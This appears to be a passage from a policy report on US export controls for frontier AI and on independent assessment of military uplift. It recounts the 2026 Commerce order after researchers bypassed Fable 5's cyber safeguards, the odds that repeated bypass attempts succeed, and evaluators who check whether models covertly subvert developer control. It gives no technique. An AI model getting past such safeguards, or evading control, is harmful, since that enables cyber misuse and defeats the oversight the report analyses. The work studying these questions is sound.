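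A foreign staff officer who uses a model through a website does not receive the weights, because the model runs on the developer's servers and only questions and answers cross the border. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no "commodity, software, or technology". WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the guidance and describes how far BIS has moved from it. By the earlier reasoning, an officer who opened an account under a false name could gain the full 2.7-fold improvement in planning without a licence, and the developer's own customer checks would be the main obstacle. Even an honestly opened account can be used to extract a model's abilities through the kind of copying that the NSA warned about in September.

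The government tried to control remote use with its November 2026 rule, though the rule applies to chips and not to models. A company now needs a licence to export advanced chips, or servers containing them, if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a Group D:5 country such as China. The limit is 12 million units of BIS's measure of chip performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% of top speed, that many would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations.

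The limit of 760 H100s severely restricts training a frontier model but only mildly restricts using a model. Eight H100s can run many of the larger open models, so 760 are enough for 95 such servers, far more than a brigade's planning staff would need. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from building powerful models with rented American chips, and it does little to stop customers from using existing ones.

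According to Holland & Knight, the BIS requirement also applies when an intermediary uses the data centre to supply AI models to a Chinese company. A company in Malaysia that hosted an American model for Chinese customers might therefore count towards the limit. Data centres inside the United States appear to fall outside the rule, because chips installed there have not been exported. If so, a Chinese company could use the same model on a server in Virginia, provided the developer accepted it as a customer.

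The legal basis for controlling remote use is also uncertain. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it clearer authority over remote access, but the bill has not become law. WilmerHale questions whether the existing statute covers everything in the new rule, so a company that challenged the rule might have a better chance than most challengers.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the rule partly by the danger that rivals will use AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and "advanced conventional weapons". Commerce therefore counts conventional military gains, which developers' safety frameworks leave out, among its reasons for controlling AI, but it does not require anyone to measure them. The trigger is again an amount of computing, this time in a data centre.

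### Capable models from elsewhere

American controls have less effect when a foreign army can get a comparable model from another country. In the supply example, a rival's model produces a usable plan in 33 hours, compared with 30 for the American one. Refusing to export the American model would lengthen the foreign staff's planning by about 10%, and the American developer would lose the whole sale. A foreign army can already run the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 without any government's permission.

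The 2025 rule's provision on foreign-made weights covered some models trained abroad on American-designed chips. It would have been hard to enforce against a China-based developer, which does not need BIS's permission to supply the Chinese army and has little reason to admit which chips it used. An agreement among allies to restrict the same models would cover more of the market, but not the Chinese suppliers that matter most in this case.

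Export controls are less suited to a model whose military uplift comes mainly from general ability, because an open or foreign model will probably match it within months. A model whose uplift depends on rare data, or on a skill nobody else has yet developed, is a better candidate. Officials could get help telling the two apart from a test, provided they also tested the foreign alternatives, but not from a count of training operations.

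### Whom the controls bind

Export controls limit what foreign militaries gain from a model, but not what the US military gains. A sale to the Pentagon is not an export, and exceptions generally allow the government to send controlled items to its own personnel overseas. A finding that a model nearly triples a planning staff's output could lead BIS to refuse a licence for a foreign army, and could also lead the Pentagon to order more copies.

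The controls can also restrain friendly armies. The 2025 rule presumed approval for exports to 18 foreign destinations, which included only 12 of the 31 NATO members other than the United States. Poland, which borders Ukraine, was not among them, so exports there would have faced a presumption of refusal unless the exporter qualified for an exception. If a test had shown that a model would greatly strengthen the Polish army, officials might have used the result to justify either approval or refusal, depending on whether they saw that gain as an aim of the alliance or as a danger.

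Commerce may not make that choice alone. When BIS (2026) released the November 2026 rule, it announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it and directed its release. WilmerHale inferred from this that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule. Even if CAISI passed a finding to BIS, which is also part of Commerce, the White House or the Treasury could decide what to do about it.

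## What did the June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models show?

The June 2026 order showed that the US government can make a developer withdraw a frontier model within hours by sending it a private letter. It gives less reason for confidence in how officials decide to send one, because the Commerce Department published no evidence, most of what outsiders know about the finding comes from Anthropic, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful. The concern was cyber attacks, so nobody had to judge how much the models would help an army to plan or choose targets.

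### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cyber defenders.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter is quoted in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

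| Date | Event | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Release | The public | A few cyber-defence partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick's first letter | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Lutnick's second letter | No customers | Approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Commerce lifts the controls | No customers until the next day | Approved US organisations |
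| 1 July | Anthropic restores access | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks continuing about others |

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic turned both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a Canadian engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa also counted as a foreign person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the added difficulty that many requests reach a model through other companies' software. Anthropic would also have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees. It later changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect citizenship data, according to HSF Kramer, so it might be able to comply with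 another such order more narrowly.

The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) warned that barring them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Two weeks later, Lutnick exempted these employees, the approved organisations and those organisations' foreign staff from the restriction on Mythos 5.

### An export without a shipment

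Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal provisions that Lutnick relied on in his "is informed" letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows Commerce to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

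Neither provision obviously covers a ban on every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the use of the military-intelligence rule odd because that rule applies to a defined set of countries. It also notes that Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills give some factual support to the worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

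It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet is an export, because the customer never receives the weights. Lutnick's letter covered the models, whereas the abandoned 4E091 control covered model weights. Mayer Brown cites three Commerce opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of software as outside the export rules.

Harvard Law Review compares a model to an ordinary computer program. Under the regulations, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not an export, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct its source code. Commerce could argue that users can likewise copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. But if the possibility of laborious reconstruction does not make sharing a program an export, it is hard to see why it should make giving access to a model one.

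Rozenshtein offers Commerce a better argument. Some model answers might themselves count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop or use controlled equipment, such as tools for cyber attack. This would justify blocking only those answers. To defend a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate them from harmless ones, which was in dispute.

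### The bypass and Anthropic's reply

The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. Rozenshtein recounts the official case as described by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, who claimed that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

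In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws in tests. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, which all eight other models Anthropic tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce.

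Anthropic was claiming that the bypass gave an attacker no uplift over the best available alternative. If so, the order did not deny a foreign intelligence service the ability shown in Amazon's report, because the service could use Kimi K2.7 instead.

However, a test that every model passes cannot show how far apart the models are. For example, Fable 5 and its weaker competitors might all find ten out of ten easy flaws, but with the safeguards bypassed, Fable 5 might find eight out of ten harder ones while the others find one. Anthropic's comparison answers the evidence in Amazon's report, but it does not by itself show that the same bypass would fail on harder tasks. Anthropic says that the technique was narrow and exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. Outsiders would need results on harder flaws to check this, and neither Anthropic nor the government has published any from the dispute.

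The strength of the safeguards mattered greatly because Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues for intervention on the grounds that, if users could easily bypass the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose risks that would prompt the government to act against any other technology. That principle is reasonable, but whether it justified this order depends on how easy the bypass was and how much capability it unlocked.

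### Evidence and testing

On the day of the order, the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the company had to infer which report had prompted the order. The order was not a complete surprise, though. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Public accounts do not establish when officials first raised the bypass or how long Anthropic had to fix it.

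Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" and "wasn't based on a phone call", but would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre.

Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the order. The State, Defense and Energy departments examine applications for export licences, but Commerce does not need their formal approval to send an "is informed" letter. It could therefore cite a danger from foreign military intelligence services without asking the Pentagon, which knows far more about what those services can already do. Officials may still have consulted the Pentagon informally.

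The tests of the fix are somewhat more reassuring. Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to block the technique, and reported that it succeeds more than 99% of the time. CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Outside testing is better evidence than a developer's own, but this account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were extraordinarily strong, the case for withdrawing the model from all customers looks weaker.

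A 99% success rate also means less against a persistent attacker than it seems to. If one attempt in a hundred gets through, and each attempt is independent, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

Real bypass attempts are unlikely to be independent, and Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate bypasses. It says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often.

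### The conditions for lifting the order

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with officials on "protocols and standards and releases for Mythos, Fable and future models", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, in a passage quoted in LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian article drawing on Reuters.

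In its own published list of commitments, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work alongside the evaluators, and a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. It described some of this as a continuation of existing work, but the conditions go well beyond fixing one bypass, since they give officials an ongoing role in the release of Anthropic's future models.

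Neither list includes a measurable limit, so a developer could not tell from them how serious a bypass must be before Commerce acts again. To fill this gap, Anthropic proposed a scale that it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could obtain it.

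The score for added capability measures uplift, and by Anthropic's account Amazon's bypass would have scored low on it. A scale that developers write could favour them. But if both sides had agreed on one before 9 June, they could have argued about a score instead of whether a bypass amounted to a cyber weapon.

### Could anyone contest the order?

Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence, but an application would have asked Commerce for permission, not challenged its finding. Anthropic objected in public, complied, and negotiated. HSF Kramer concludes that cooperation may get a company a faster and better result than litigation. Cooperation was certainly faster here, since Anthropic regained its models in 18 days but took more than five months to win its case against the Pentagon in California.

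The quick settlement doesn't show that the finding was right or that the conditions were fair. Until it settled, Anthropic was without the use of its newest products, weeks after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company in that position has good reason to accept conditions even if it thinks the evidence is poor.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, did. Legion sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June to have the order set aside, because its developers in Canada had lost access to Fable 5, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion dropped its claims after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported in *Legal Tech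 Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, so the judge never had to decide whether access to a model is an export.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the missing evidence in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June. They asked who had tested the models, whether Commerce had held competitors to the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, which would have been a sensible way to check a secret finding, but Commerce was not obliged to answer a letter from four members.

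### The Pentagon dispute in the background

When Lutnick wrote, the Pentagon was already excluding Anthropic from its contracts over the limits the company had placed on military use. Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the export order, writing of the Pentagon's earlier decision to expel Anthropic that "every passing day proves why that was the right move". The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar cyber skills. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted speculation that officials were singling the company out.

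The August ruling against the Pentagon made that suspicion more plausible. Judge Lin found that the February and March measures came from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But Lin did not rule on the June order, which came from a different department. She also had officials' posts and memoranda as evidence of their motives, and apart from Hegseth's remark, little such evidence has emerged about the June order.

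Several facts point away from retaliation. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little to gain from inventing a problem. Lutnick lifted the order within three weeks. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners at first (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), which suggests that officials were worried about more than one company. However, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a legal order after reportedly turning a request down.

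The public evidence doesn't establish the motive for the June order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record for the earlier measures "slim", and Commerce has published no record for June. A published record matters more when the government is already in conflict with the company, because without one officials cannot easily show that they acted on the finding.

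The Pentagon feared that Claude would refuse lawful military requests, while Commerce feared that Fable 5 would comply with dangerous ones. Both could be right, because soldiers and the public use different versions. But Anthropic satisfied Commerce by blocking more requests, and three months later a federal appeals court held that training a model to refuse tasks can count as "manipulating" it. A developer that changes its model in response to a finding would therefore have to keep the government's version separate.

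### Value as a precedent

The June order was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig. It has more force as a threat than as law. Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process in the June executive order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

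Commerce could act just as quickly on a finding about conventional military uplift, provided the developer was American and ran a closed model on its own servers. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS instead identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control on any model that has them, so that developers know the limit in advance. Officials could base such a control on existing tests for cyber skills, but they would first have to create tests for military planning or targeting.

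## Which arrangements would make the assessment more independent?

The most promising arrangement is a panel of security-cleared reviewers whom Congress appoints and pays, with a legal right to evidence from the developer and the Pentagon. Nobody has set one up for AI. The outside reviews that developers began in autumn 2026 are progress on other risks, but their announced subjects do not include conventional military capability, and the companies choose their own reviewers.

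### Separating the promoter from the regulator

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission was responsible for both promoting commercial nuclear power and licensing power stations as safe. Critics thought that its promotional role weakened its safety licensing. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, giving licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and promotion to a research agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

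A similar split would suit the Commerce Department, which both promotes the AI industry and tests its models. The NRC's funding is also worth copying. The NRC recovers most of its budget through fees on the companies it licenses, so a company pays for its inspector but cannot choose a more lenient one. The central fund in the Gujarat experiment worked similarly.

It is less clear that splitting the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made reactors safer. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, President Carter's commission of inquiry found that some of the AEC's promotional attitude had survived at the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulators. Presidents can also still influence the NRC. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of its five commissioners.

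The bigger problem for assessing military uplift is that Congress did not extend the split to weapons. The research agency took over the weapons laboratories and supervised their safety itself. In 1988 Congress added an outside safety board for these sites, but the board can only make recommendations to the energy secretary. A civilian AI regulator modelled on the NRC could likewise end up without authority over the AI that the Pentagon buys.

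### A test office inside the Pentagon

In 1983 Congress created an operational test office in the Pentagon because lawmakers doubted the tests that the armed services ran on weapons they wanted to buy. Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress, not to the officials in charge of buying. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective when typical troops use it.

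This office could measure uplift better than any other existing body. It has the troops, the secret doctrine and experience of realistic trials, and it could run the same trial with and without the model. But its main task is to catch weapons that work badly, and a $200 million prototype agreement is normally too small to count as a major programme. The law also largely bars a contractor's employees from taking part in the operational test of their own product. This limits the seller's influence on the result, but in a test of a language model it would exclude the people who know best how to use it well.

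The Pentagon also controls the office's staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the staff cut by about half, to 46 people, and said this would save more than $300 million a year. He could weaken the office this way without disputing any of its findings. The later proposal to cut the office's budget by two-thirds would go further.

Secrecy has already reduced what the office publishes. In its annual report for 2021, it moved some details of weapons' problems into an edition for Congress and officials, so outside engineers who might have spotted an error could no longer see them.

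### The board that decides on software flaws

When a US agency finds an unknown flaw in software, it may want to keep it secret for spying or attack. Under the vulnerabilities equities process, whose current charter the White House published in November 2017, a board decides whether to tell the manufacturer. The board includes officials from the NSA and the CIA, which use such flaws, and from the departments of Commerce, State and Homeland Security. If the members cannot agree, they vote.

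Board members must weigh a software flaw's value for intelligence and military operations against the harm to everyone who runs the software. Few other government procedures require officials to weigh a gain for their own side against the harm to others. A similar board could decide whether the NSA must share a model's test results with its developer, which the June executive order leaves to officials' discretion.

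The board's weaknesses would carry over as well. The members who want to use a flaw also vote on it, and the NSA provides the secretariat. The charter exempts some flaws that agencies obtained under confidentiality agreements, so a developer and an agency could perhaps keep a finding about a model away from such a board by signing such an agreement. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal 2023 but not how many it kept, so outsiders can't tell whether it discloses most of them.

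### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In September 2026 Anthropic, followed by OpenAI, pledged to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. They could repeat a developer's tests, which no outsider could do before.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence that giving outside reviewers internal access can change a conclusion. METR spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff to learn how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic's public August risk report "overall understates" the speed-up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but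 thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others go faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. A reviewer of military tests would need the same right, but METR's agreement is with Anthropic, not the Pentagon, which could classify even the fact that a test had taken place.

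METR's access would also fall short in a military assessment. Six of its employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but they cannot see customer data, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Soldiers' and analysts' requests to Claude are customer data, and Anthropic mostly cannot see them on classified networks either. An embedded evaluator could therefore learn about the model but would not know the army's baseline.

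The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes checking a developer's own tests from applying independent methods. No developer's framework requires a test of targeting or supply planning, so there may be no such test to check, and evaluators would have to provide their own test and staff officers.

None of the assignments so far is on military uplift. On 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, will spend four months looking for signs that models covertly subvert their developers' control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as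 deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. The assignment closest to a military subject is at Anthropic, where the non-profit SecureBio is reviewing the risk report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

Critics think OpenAI has kept too much control. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises OpenAI for often approving individual team members and choosing which employees they may talk to. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but others make similar complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it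 won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Apollo's publication terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), give OpenAI some control over what Apollo publishes. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

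Evaluators are funded in different ways. METR relies on donations and charges no fee, although developers give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators have argued against such ties in an open letter. Accenture also sells services to the US government, including the military, so it would be an awkward choice to judge whether the military gains too much.

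A developer can punish any of these reviewers by not inviting them back. Anthropic's access tiers also put less direct pressure on evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, need approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review, so SecureBio could risk losing that chance if it wrote a harsh report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its talks, and it had become more open within days.

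### The White House accord's auditors

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September each promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and reports to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that problems are fixed.

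The accord does not list conventional military capability among its risks, so an auditor could approve every control at a company whose model had tripled an army's rate of strikes. Only four of the eight companies that agreed in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks signed the accord: Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and xAI. Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Reflection did not.

Each company finds its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the signatories agreed on no common auditor or single method of testing. The accord is voluntary, so a company could replace an unwelcome auditor without breaking any law, and outside bodies might not learn why. OpenAI counts its embedded assessments towards its promise, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so some of these audits may be those same assessments.

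The signatories acknowledged that it may make sense to turn the accord into law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed a stronger arrangement, with mandatory testing by qualified outsiders and a government agency that could block or withdraw a model, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. This would provide the power the accord lacks. But the tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, so a model that only made an army better at planning or targeting would pass.

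### Outside assessors for the classified benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists wants an outside check on how the NSA's director decides which models are dangerously good at hacking. The Pentagon would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres to assess the standards, and cleared agencies would still make the final decision. These centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, are non-profit laboratories that work under long-term government contracts.

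This is practical because the centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, though they do depend on the Pentagon's. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, an earlier proposal for a laboratory at the Commerce Department, counts it as a strength that such a centre's long partnership with its sponsor "ensures alignment with government priorities". This alignment is useful for assessing whether a model helps foreign hackers, but it is a weakness when assessing whether the sponsor's own forces gain too much. Having Commerce as the sponsor would reduce the problem.

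Because of secrecy, a centre that found the NSA's threshold badly set might be able to tell only the NSA. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts this with approvals of drugs and vehicles, where outsiders can challenge a decision through some combination of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the benchmark classified but publishing the test of computing power or capability used to choose which models officials review. Developers would then know when to expect a review, but not whether the benchmark was sound.

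Making a test compulsory isn't enough to make it effective. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to keep up. The institute also thinks that, with only about five leading laboratories, government assessors might be quicker and more independent than a new private industry. That may be true for public releases, but when the government is the customer, its own assessors have a stake in the result.

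### A cleared panel that reports to Congress

A panel with security clearances has once done something close to an uplift assessment. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members the president nominates and the Senate confirms, reported on the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It studied classified cases and found none involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In effect, the board compared the programme with the tools investigators already had, and it published its conclusion without releasing the classified files. Congress ended the bulk collection the next year, although Edward Snowden's leaks and a court ruling also pushed it to act.

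A panel for AI could be given a broader task, covering planning, targeting and surveillance, with the baseline stated each time. It would not need to run every test, just as the colleges in Gujarat repeated only some of the readings. Suppose that a developer and the Pentagon report ten tests of a model and the panel secretly picks two to repeat. If one of the ten results is distorted, the panel has a 20% chance of picking it. If three are, its chance of picking at least one is 53%:

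1 − (7/10 × 6/9) ≈ 0.53

Those odds are modest for one model but build up over many, and the testers could never know which results the panel would repeat.

The oversight board's later history shows the risk of letting a president appoint the members. In January 2025 Trump removed three of them, which left the board without enough members to take formal decisions. A panel within GAO, Congress's audit office, would be harder to dismantle, because a president cannot dismiss GAO's head and Congress sets GAO's budget. The executive would still issue the reviewers' security clearances and hold the documents, so it could delay the reviewers or limit what they saw. Congress would need to write the reviewers' right of access into law and require agencies to report each refusal to the relevant committees.

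Recruiting panel members would be difficult. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way are scarce and increasingly work in the private sector. Some members would probably have worked for a developer or hope to, so they would need to declare their interests and wait before taking a job with one.

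The panel could not restrict a model itself. It would depend on committee members to act on its report, which they might be unable to discuss in public, and legislators who liked the capability could ignore the report. Requiring the panel to publish its conclusion, as the oversight board did, would at least let voters ask questions.

### Publishing contract terms and test results

The Pentagon and the developers could disclose more without creating a new body. The Pentagon could publish the clauses that limit how it may use each model, and say who may change the filters. For every government variant, the developer could publish the version tested, the number of tests, the number withheld, and whether the withheld results changed its conclusion. In the earlier example of ten planning tests, readers would learn that two were withheld and that their results changed the conclusion.

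OpenAI and the Pentagon added their clause on domestic surveillance within days of OpenAI publishing part of the contract, which is some evidence that disclosure works. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. She is writing about loss of control over AI, but her point applies at least as strongly to military uplift, which has no accepted method of measurement.

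Outside readers need no government funding and have no obligations to the companies. Suppliers bear the risk, since Anthropic was excluded within days of its public criticism. A legal duty on every supplier to share its assessments with outside readers would keep any one company from standing out. The annual defence bill could include this duty. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls for the fiscal 2027 bill to include safeguards on military AI.

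Disclosure rules fail when officials classify the useful information. They would sometimes have good reason to, because an adversary might infer which capabilities interest the Pentagon from even the number of withheld tests. A company could also comply with vague stock phrases. Only someone with security clearance can find out whether a withheld result should be secret, so disclosure rules would work best alongside a cleared panel.

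### Comparing the designs

The scores run from 0 (none) to 3 (strong). They are judgements about military uplift only, so an arrangement that works well against biological risk may score poorly. Adding up a row would be misleading, because good access does not make up for having no power to act.

| Design | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian regulator on the NRC's model | 1: the military would probably be exempt | 2: could hire model testers, but lacks the army's baseline | 2: fees set by law, but a president can dismiss its leaders | 2: could refuse a public release, but not a Pentagon purchase |
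| Pentagon test office | 3: has troops, doctrine and secret networks | 2: skilled at trials, less so at drawing out a model's abilities | 1: reports to Congress, but the Pentagon controls its staff | 1: can hold up major weapons, but not small prototypes |
| Board like the one for software flaws | 2: members hold clearances, but see only what agencies submit | 2: knows intelligence and cyber operations better than planning | 1: agencies that want the capability vote | 2: could require disclosure, but not limit use |
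| Embedded evaluators | 2: deep inside the company, but no view of military use | 2: know models, but lack staff officers | 1: the developer chooses them, though some take no fee | 0: can publish, subject to redaction |
| Accord auditors | 1: whatever each company agrees to show | 1: no common standard for who qualifies | 1: the company picks and can replace them | 1: a board committee must fix faults in controls |
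| Defence research centres | 2: cleared, but the proposal covers only cyber | 2: strong on cyber, with no role yet in planning or targeting | 1: free of developers' money, but not the Pentagon's | 0: agencies keep the decision |
| Cleared panel reporting to Congress | 2: a legal right to evidence, which agencies could obstruct | 2: could combine both kinds of knowledge, if it can recruit | 2: Congress pays, but the executive grants clearances | 1: advises people who can change the law |
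| Disclosure rules | 1: only what officials leave unclassified | 2: any specialist can check the published part | 3: readers depend on neither side | 0: relies on others to respond |
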